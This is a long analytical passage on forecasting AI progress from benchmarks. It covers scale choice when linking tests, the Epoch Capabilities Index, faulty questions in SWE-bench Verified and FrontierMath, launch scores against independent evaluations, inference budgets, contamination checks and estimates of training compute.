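Costa also compared six systems' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. The slope depended heavily on the scale.

| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 (95% interval 0.793 to 1.159) |
| Probit | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm | 1.984 |

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so a rise from 98 to 99 percent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 67 percent. The probit, which is based on the normal distribution, stretches the scale in a similar way.

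Two hypothetical models show how the slopes can differ so much. Suppose one scores 80 percent on the old test and 60 percent on the new, and the other scores 90 and 77. The gap between them is 10 percentage points on the old test and 17 on the new, so the slope is 1.7. On the logit scale both gaps are about 0.8, so the slope is about 1. On a logarithmic scale the slope is about 2.1.

When measured in percentage points, progress in Costa's data appears to become 31 percent faster after the field moved to MMLU-Pro, but its pace barely changes when measured in logits. Logits account for the limits of 0 and 100 percent, but Costa points out that this alone doesn't make them correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability on any scale. A forecaster who joins them should at least check whether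 the forecast changes much on another reasonable scale.

### How many models a link needs

A slope close to 1 is weak evidence that a link is sound if the data could not have revealed a problem. Costa calculated that his two comparisons had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference from 1 only if the difference was about 25 percent. The chance of detecting the difference he observed was 6 percent for MMLU on the logit scale, barely above the 5 percent rate of false alarms, and 63 percent for METR.

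Detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 31 models for METR's tests and 23 for MMLU, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. METR retested only 14 models, and under the same assumptions even all 14 would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 16 percent or more. An unnoticed 10 percent error in the slope would move the date of the tenth doubling by about four months at METR's current doubling rate.

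Doubling the spread of the models' scores on the old test improves the precision of the slope as much as quadrupling the number of models. But models at the extremes are the hardest to use, because developers may have withdrawn the weakest ones, and the strongest may already score close to 100 percent on the old test.

A long trend may need several links in a row, and their slopes multiply. If each of three slopes has a standard error of 6 percent, similar to Costa's estimate for METR, the combined slope has a standard error of about 10 percent.

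Results from a second organization that had tested the same models over the same years could help show whether a jump came from the models or the test. Costa's record has little data of this kind because 73 percent of its quantitative results come from METR. The record includes 16 sources, but its results are as concentrated as if fewer than two sources had contributed equally. Only 6 of the 71 results come from peer-reviewed publications. These figures describe only the sample Costa selected.

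### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Instead of linking tests in pairs, an analyst can link many at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. They assume that:

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is steep, scores rise from near 0 to near 100 percent over a small range of ability, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

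Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They used a program to find the ability of each model, and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, that best reproduced these scores. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 (medium) scores 150.

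The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume that models improve over time. Even so, the ability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with some benchmarks left out at random, and the median growth rate was 0.54, so the result doesn't depend on one or two tests.

An individual model's estimated ability is less secure, because the program estimates all the values together. Suppose a hard benchmark has a slope of 2, and a model with a well-established ability of 2.0 scores 12 percent on it. The formula then gives the benchmark a difficulty of 3.0, and a second model that scores 50 percent gets an ability of 3.0. If an evaluator later retests the first model with better tools and it scores 27 percent, the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls to 2.5. The second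 model's estimated ability also falls to 2.5, though nobody has retested it. At 0.55 units a year, that drop equals about 11 months of progress.

Real revisions should usually be smaller, since Ho and colleagues included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. But new tests are especially prone to this problem. Most models score near zero on them, and in that range large differences in ability hardly affect the score. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these tests are. A model that does well on one may therefore get an ability estimate that is too high at first and falls once other strong models have taken the test.

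The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes, because a single number cannot show where a model is strong and where it is weak. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding more coding tests would therefore tend to raise Claude models' index scores relative to other models'. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

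Ho and colleagues also linked their scale to METR's time horizons, using models that had both figures:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, but an error of only 0.1 units in ability, about two months of progress, changes the horizon by 45 percent. Naam's comparison in the previous section, which used the ECI to extend METR's horizons, depends on this kind of conversion.

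### Looking for an acceleration

Researchers can use a long series of linked scores to look for changes in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, used a program to find the breakpoint, and divided the second slope by the first. They tested this method on simulated data with known rates of progress. When the data had moderate noise and the rate doubled for all models, they detected the change within two to three months.

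Ho and colleagues also simulated steady progress, and the method falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration, then with that rate of false alarms a positive result raises the probability only to about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues reasonably recommend using the method alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate.

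On real data, the breakpoint was in about April 2024. The rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. They also extrapolated the September 2024 trend over the following year, and the forecast was slightly too low. The date was a deliberately difficult choice because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just afterward.

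Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well several curves predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of math benchmarks. The ECI also includes math benchmarks, so the three results are not all independent.

### Item-response models and fixed anchors

The ECI is a simplified version of item-response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Item-response theory usually applies the same kind of formula to each question instead of each benchmark. It can compare models that answered different questions, as long as enough questions or models overlap.

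Educational testers often fit item response models to data from thousands of students. AI evaluators have far fewer AI models to test, and many of those are close relatives. Ten versions of one company's model tend to fail the same questions, so testing them gives less information about difficulty than testing ten unrelated models would. Costa cites *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), in whose simulations small or clustered samples of models could make both question difficulties and model rankings unstable. Samples of models whose abilities were not normally distributed could cause the same problem.

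Keeping the estimates for some questions fixed would reduce one source of instability. Costa recommends this method, called fixed-parameter calibration, over simply joining leaderboards, and cites *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator first estimates the difficulty and slope of a set of anchor questions. New models then answer the anchors and some new questions, and the evaluator places the new questions on the old scale without re-estimating the anchors. Adding a model this way does not change earlier models' scores.

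Scores that never change make a series easier to forecast from, but they can still be wrong. An error in the first estimate of an anchor's difficulty stays in every later score, whereas re-estimating everything would eventually reduce it. Anchors can also leak into training data or become too easy, and an anchor that every new model answers correctly doesn't help link the new scores to the old ones.

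Bayesian versions of the ECI give a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty, while least squares gives one best set. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) follows such a version by Alexander Barry but gives each model four abilities instead of one. On the ability it labels fluid intelligence, a straight trend would pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028. But four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which placed the human groups slightly differently and moved the dates by a few months to years. A forecaster who ran the program only once could have published either set of dates without knowing about the other.

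### Late data on unreleased models

A trend can also change even if the tests stay the same, because some models' scores are published late or never. On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after an 11-week review of the company's internal data. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

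These scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal tests to Epoch's public data, so a score on Anthropic's index can't be compared directly with a public one.

The estimated acceleration had already changed several times. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders estimated in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was on trend on the public index. Anthropic's index gave a different result. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates an acceleration of 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on the breakpoint. A later breakpoint leaves fewer models to determine the second slope, so a single strong model can make it very steep.

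According to the blog TheZvi, the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of those models had finished training between July and October.

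The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval, but the added models changed how the trend looked. TheZvi argues that with public models alone, one could still describe Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. The new points come at the end of the series, where they most affect the recent slope. In Mankiw and Shapiro's terms, the revision was mostly "news", because it came from additional models rather than corrections to old scores.

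Release delays make progress look slower in public data only if the delays are growing. If every company released its models three months after finishing them, the public trend would be three months behind but equally steep. If the delay grew from one month to four over a year, the models released in that year would cover only nine months of internal progress, and growth would look a quarter slower than it was. A shrinking delay would make growth look faster than it was. Outsiders seldom know whether the delay is steady, growing or shrinking, because companies rarely say when they finished training a model.

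At 1.9 times the old rate, progress that would have taken two years takes about 13 months, or between 9 and 16 months across METR's interval. METR's overall judgment was also that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That wider range is a judgment rather than the result of a fit, and it is the better guide to how uncertain the acceleration is.

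The acceleration estimate depends on the earlier period used for comparison, and METR warned that Anthropic's growth in that period, between 2023 and 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 10 percent higher than the measured one, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.7. The breakpoint that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024 suggests that a comparison period starting before then includes slower growth across the industry, which makes the recent rate look more exceptional. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may therefore exaggerate real improvement.

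Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's report of about 100 pages. It removed the detailed description of the data and the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

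METR's access revealed a problem that readers of Anthropic's publications could not have found. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. If Anthropic releases the newer models, outsiders can run public benchmarks on them to see whether the public index also shows faster growth. That would test the acceleration on different tasks but would not reproduce METR's estimate, which also requires the internal scores.

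## Faulty questions, launch scores and contamination

Linking puts scores from different tests on one scale but keeps any errors in them. A score may be misleading because the test contains faulty questions, because the developer tested the model under conditions that nobody else can reproduce, or because the model had already been exposed to the answers. These errors can be several times larger than the sampling error that evaluators usually publish, and some of them change the shape of a trend as well as its level.

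### How faulty questions distort a score

Suppose a share q of a test's questions are faulty, for example because the answer key is wrong. A model solves a share a of the sound questions and happens to match the key on a share b of the faulty ones. Its score is:

score = (1 − q) × a + q × b

A good model seldom matches a wrong answer key, so b is usually close to zero and the score can't rise much above 1 − q. If 15 percent of the questions are faulty, a perfect model scores about 85 percent.

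Near that ceiling, faulty questions can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A solves 96 percent of the sound questions and gives the keyed answer on 5 percent of the faulty ones. Model B solves 92 percent of the sound questions but gives the keyed answer on 35 percent of the faulty ones, perhaps because it tends to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. A scores 82.4 percent and B scores 83.5, so the weaker model leads. Errors of this size rarely change the order when models are far apart on the sound questions.

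Auditors had found many such errors before 2026. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-examined 5,700 questions from MMLU and estimated that about 6.5 percent of the test's questions contained an error. Of the virology questions checked, 57 percent had errors. In 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse estimated that published research conflicted with the official answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields.

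An average error rate understates the problem for strong models, because faulty questions are concentrated among those that models still fail. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, is an example. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the problem was fixed. The model writes a fix, and a program runs tests that the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and three experts reviewed each candidate task.

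On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4 percent.

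In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. One set of tests, for instance, tried to load a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests also checked for two others. The remaining 7 had miscellaneous faults.

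OpenAI deliberately audited the tasks that a strong model failed most often, so the 59.4 percent is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of the full set, which is a minimum because the other 362 tasks may have faults too. o3 consistently passed the tests for those 362, so the tests can't be rejecting every correct fix, but some may be accepting wrong ones.

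If the 82 faulty tasks were all impossible, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which OpenAI described as a slowdown. Failures fell by about a quarter on the full test, but on the other 418 tasks they would have fallen by more than two thirds, from 10.4 to 3.2 percent. A forecaster who inferred from the raw scores that progress was slowing would have been misled by the test's ceiling.

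That ceiling is only approximate. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently by using details that were not in the task description. In one case, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added it around version 4.1. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while leaked information raised them, and the two effects cannot be separated using the total score.

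Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a test's useful information comes from questions close to the limit of what models can do, so as models improve, it comes increasingly from the hardest questions. In the audit, errors were also concentrated in the hardest questions. Esposito and Zhang also expect hard questions to leak less often than easy ones, because specialists write them and fewer people circulate them. GPT-5.2's 31 tasks are a counterexample, at least for tests built from public code.

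### The corrections to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of several hundred difficult math problems whose answers a program can check. Nearly all of them are unpublished. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 123 problems were corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 were corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent, were corrected or removed. Early human reviews had put the error rate at about 1 in 20, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing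 agency's account of the update.

Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that rankings stayed much the same but scores rose across the board. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4 percent on the original Tiers 1–3 in the launch table of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Digital Applied, citing a secondary leaderboard, reports 87.7 percent for the same model on the corrected version.

The correction alone could account for the model's higher later score. Epoch AI changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, leaving 57.3 percent untouched. If the model got no credit on the faulty problems when it scored 52.4 percent, it must have solved about 91 percent of the sound ones, which is close to its later score.

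The numbers don't fit as well on Tier 4. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4 to 72.5 percent and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The first figure is 17 of the 48 private problems. With seven problems removed and 12 corrected, the model could reach at most 29 of 41, or 71 percent, without solving any other new problem. To do that, it would have to solve every corrected problem, even though it had solved well under two thirds of the sound ones. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives an even higher corrected score of about 75 percent. The later runs probably also benefited from luck or different settings, and with so few problems, two runs can easily differ by several points.

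The faulty problems also flattened the trend. If models get no credit on them, a rise from 10 to 50 percent on the original Tiers 1–3 corresponds to a rise from 17 to 87 percent on the sound problems, or 70 points instead of 40. Adding a fixed number of points to every old score would not fix the slope, because high scores need a larger correction than low ones.

An estimate made before the correction may show how faulty questions affect a forecast. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times to see how many it could ever solve. The share solved at least once seemed to level off below 50 percent. Across all the runs of all the models Epoch AI had on file, the share was 57 percent, and the researcher guessed that repeating those runs would not raise it above 70 percent. The guess was about the models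 of the time, so higher scores from newer models don't refute it. But 57 percent is almost exactly the share of Tiers 1–3 that later turned out to be sound. The match may be partly a coincidence, since models could have failed some sound problems and matched some wrong answers in the key. Even so, errors in the answer key probably explain a good part of the apparent limit on the models.

### Launch scores and later runs

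In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, when most rivals scored about 2 percent. On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that the set of problems had changed between the two tests.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why its results differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power per problem, and it tested on 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The set of problems can't be the whole explanation. In April, o3 solved 10 percent of the 290 problems, or 29. If the 290 included all 180 earlier problems, o3 would have scored at most 16 percent on the earlier set, even if all 29 solved problems came from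 it. At least 9 of the 15 points between the two results must therefore have come from the model version, the scaffold, the computing power or chance.

The amount of reasoning allowed was probably important. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap, scoring 32 percent in OpenAI's test and 11 percent in Epoch AI's, according to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Elliot Glazer, the lead author of the FrontierMath paper, commented on the post that OpenAI had let the model reason for drastically longer than ordinary users could. The post's author, who had doubted that better elicitation explained the gap, conceded that they had not known this.

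OpenAI's 25 percent may well have been a true score for that system on that budget. The mistake was to plot it next to the rivals' 2 percent as if all the models had taken the same test. On the logit scale, a rise from 2 to 10 percent is about 60 percent as large as a rise from 2 to 25. A forecaster who needed to know what customers could soon use should have waited for Epoch AI's figure, while one interested in the most anyone could get out of a model had reason to keep OpenAI's.

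For one 2026 model, the developer's score matched the outside evaluator's. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro before its release and reported a score of 50 percent on Tiers 1–3 in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI listed the same 50.0 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro in its table for GPT-5.5. Both figures may come from the same run, in which case the match doesn't confirm the score. Even so, forecasters had a score from a known procedure on the day of release.

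Independent testing did not make the launch scores final, because an outside evaluator who runs the same faulty test gets the same faulty result. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose within months from 52.4 percent to a figure 35 points higher. That revision was more than twice as large as o3's, which was downward.

Early independent scores also have problems, because evaluators are in a hurry and new models are often hard to reach. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally had to count these as wrong. The published score was 2 percent, or one problem. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, which is unlikely, it would have scored 19 percent. Gemini 3 Pro lost 3 of the 48 problems to the same kind of error, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 of the 290 in the lower tiers. A later rerun of Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such errors.

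For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI at first gave up on the automatic connection and typed the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand. The model scored 31 percent, against a previous record of 19 percent, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Testing a model through its website means using the website's tools and limits, but this need not change the score much. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems on the website and six on Epoch AI's usual scaffold, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Only four problems were solved in both settings, so even identical scores can involve a fair amount of chance.

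### Budgets that are too small

The o3 case suggests that launch scores are too high, but they are too low at least as often. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this second error systematically. The team, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger inference budgets than usual on five benchmarks. When a run grew too long for a model's memory, the model summarized its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.

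The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the largest one tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
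| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Evaluators already use large budgets for the two software benchmarks, which may be why more tokens added so little. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a budget 600 times larger still made almost no difference. A forecaster therefore can't apply one correction to all launch scores. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, each worth 8 points, and newer models may have trained on those problems.

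The scoring rule was generous because it counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the model couldn't identify which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right and 8.3 points when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for programming, where a user can run the code, but someone who asks a chatbot an expert-level chemistry question usually can't check five answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks.

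In other respects their figures are probably too low. They used one simple scaffold for everything, and some scores were still rising at the token limit. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in a related set of 71 cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million, so the highest measured scores on those tests are only lower bounds.

A small token budget distorts a trend if it lowers the scores of some generations of models more than others. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off at smaller budgets than those of most of their successors. Newer models used the extra tokens to solve harder problems and to solve them more reliably. If the same budget lowers an old model's score by 2 points and a new model's by 12, the measured progress between them is 10 points too small.

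Limiting the number of attempts can have the opposite effect, steepening a trend instead of flattening it. McFadyen and colleagues also divided a fixed budget among ten independent runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. This raised scores on every benchmark, but it raised newer models' scores less because they already solved more tasks in one long run. A rule that allows only one attempt therefore lowers older models' scores most and makes progress look too fast.

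Raising the token budget partway through a series of scores also distorts the trend. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it, then retested a selection of recent, strong models. Older scores stayed at the old limit. If the older models would also have scored higher with the larger budget, a trend line through both groups overstates how much the models improved. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores at a range of budgets and comparing model generations at the same budgets.

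### Testing for contamination

Repeating a test doesn't reveal contamination, so researchers look for traces it should leave, and each method has its own blind spot.

One way to check for contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote 1,205 new grade-school math problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Models that were better at reproducing the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops. If the new problems are slightly harder than the old ones, every model appears contaminated, so the differences between models are better evidence of contamination than the average drop.

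A second approach is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends, since it can't have trained on questions that did not yet exist. LiveCodeBench, a 2024 paper that collected programming-contest problems with their publication dates, found that one DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onward than on earlier ones. A sudden drop near the end of a model's training data suggests contamination, but a gradual decline may only mean that the contests have become harder. Evaluators can check this by testing models whose training data ends at other times.

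Evaluators can also compare results on public and private questions, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6. FrontierMath allows a similar comparison because OpenAI, which funded it, has access to much of it. OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but solutions to only 237 of them, and it has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the held-out ones. On Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55 percent of them and 25 percent of the shared ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro had also done better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, solving 10 of 20, compared with 5 of the 28 shared ones.

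These results don't support the suspicion that OpenAI's access inflated its scores, but they can't rule it out. OpenAI lacks the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the 95% interval around the 10-point difference runs from about −5 to +25 points. The comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more. The Tier 4 results suggest that the held-out problems there are easier, which could mask contamination. Measuring the same gap for models from Anthropic or Google, which have no access to the problems, would help correct for that difference in difficulty.

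The most direct way to check for contamination is to ask a model to recite the test. For its SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, official fix and tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. Another model judged how much specific information the tested model revealed. In strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer itself. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

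All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word, including an exact pattern for checking usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, the test it now recommends, and no model could recite a complete fix.

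A model that recites a fix must have seen it, but a strong model might have solved the task anyway. OpenAI reported that models did better on tasks they had seen, but did not say how many tasks were affected or how many points the models gained. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points. The true inflation could be smaller if some of those solutions were good guesses, or larger if leaks also helped on tasks without faults.

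Those tasks suggest that success on faulty questions is a warning sign of contamination, because a model that solves problems itself will rarely match a wrong answer key. FrontierMath's corrections allow a rough version of this check. If GPT-5.5 Pro solved 87.7 percent of the sound problems in the original Tiers 1–3, those problems account for about 50 of its 52.4 points, leaving only about 2 for the faulty ones. If the model had memorized the answers that OpenAI held, it would have matched far more of the wrong ones. The calculation assumes that the sound problems are about as hard as the corrected ones, and it cannot detect subtler help, such as training on similar problems.

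Models can also take shortcuts that don't involve contamination. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI's rules allow looking up papers, so the success was legitimate, but the problem was an easier test than its author intended.

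### What contamination does to a trend

As with errors in time horizons, a constant inflation of scores moves a trend without changing its slope, while a growing one steepens it.

Suppose the best model's true score rises from 40 to 50 to 60 percent over three annual tests, and a forecaster extends that trend to 90 percent.

| Inflation | Measured scores (%) | Slope (points a year) | Wait after the third test to reach 90% |
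|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 50, 60 | 10 | 3 years |
| Always 5 points | 45, 55, 65 | 10 | 2.5 years |
| Model has memorized 10% of the answers every year | 46, 55, 64 | 9 | 2.9 years |
| Memorized share rises from 0 to 10 to 20% | 40, 55, 68 | 14 | 1.6 years |

In the third row, memorized answers raise the score less as the model improves, because it could have solved more of those questions anyway, so the slope is slightly too low. When the memorized share grows, the slope is 40 percent too high and the predicted wait is little more than half as long as it should be, even though the first score was exactly right.

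The last row shows the most likely pattern for a public benchmark. Models trained before its release could not have seen it in that form, although the source material may already have been online. Later models train on web pages that discuss the tasks and quote the solutions. A forecaster who sees a steep recent trend on an old public benchmark should therefore check for the same acceleration on a newer or private one before trusting the trend.

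Contamination and faulty questions can also hide each other. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests held scores below about 84 percent, while leaks helped models pass some of those tests. A steady rise toward 90 percent would have looked like real progress, even though the last few points could have come largely from models knowing what the hidden tests required.

### What a later correction can recover

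Faulty questions are the easiest error to fix, particularly if the evaluator has kept the models' answers. On January 23, 2026, Epoch AI announced that its grading program had mishandled one Tier 4 problem. It regraded the saved answers without rerunning the models, and five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 configurations each got credit for one more problem, which raised their scores by 2.1 points.

Another Tier 4 problem had an error in its statement. The saved answers were useless because the models had been working on the wrong question, so Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro and one other version of GPT-5.2 solved it. The weaker models kept their old scores. Skipping them was a sensible way to save money, since they would probably have failed, but applying a correction only to strong models can steepen a trend slightly.

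Even after a developer has withdrawn a model, an evaluator can drop the faulty questions and recalculate the model's score on the rest if someone kept the result for each question. With only the total score, a forecaster can do no better than divide it by the share of sound questions, as in the FrontierMath estimates above. Costa's record of AI progress lists corrections and contamination findings as separate, dated entries, so readers can see which scores came before a fix.

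If evaluators record how many tokens a model had used at each success, they can use one long run to approximate its score at any smaller testing budget. To find its score at a larger budget, they have to test the model again while it is still available. Outsiders can't correct OpenAI's launch score for o3, because they never had access to the prerelease version or its scaffold.

Contamination causes the most lasting errors. Removing every question that a model can recite helps, but the model may have learned from questions it can't recite, and nobody can remove the answers from it to retest it fairly. New questions can measure the model's current ability, and the gap between the two scores gives a rough idea of how inflated the old one was, though linking two tests adds uncertainty. If the developer has already withdrawn the model, nobody can run the new test, and the old score stays in the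 trend with an error of unknown size.

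## Estimating training compute that developers do not disclose

When a developer doesn't disclose how much compute it used to train a model, outsiders have to estimate the figure from other information that the developer disclosed or that leaked, and they revise the estimate when they learn more. They can't check it by rerunning the training, whereas an evaluator can rerun a capability test for as long as the model is available.

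### Counting operations and counting chips

If a developer discloses the size of its model and its training data, outsiders can count the arithmetic:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of 6 in the formula. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the formula counts only the parameters in that part.

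If the developer describes its hardware instead, the formula is:

compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × running time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, usually 30 to 50 percent in large runs.

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, shows how the two formulas can be used together. It has 340 billion parameters and trained on 9 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia also reported using up to 6,144 H100 chips at 41 to 42 percent utilization, according to *Compute-intensive models*, an unsigned table from early 2025. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Nvidia did not report the running time, so the second formula can't give a separate total. Solving it for time, using the first formula's total, gives about 84 days, which is plausible for a run of that size.

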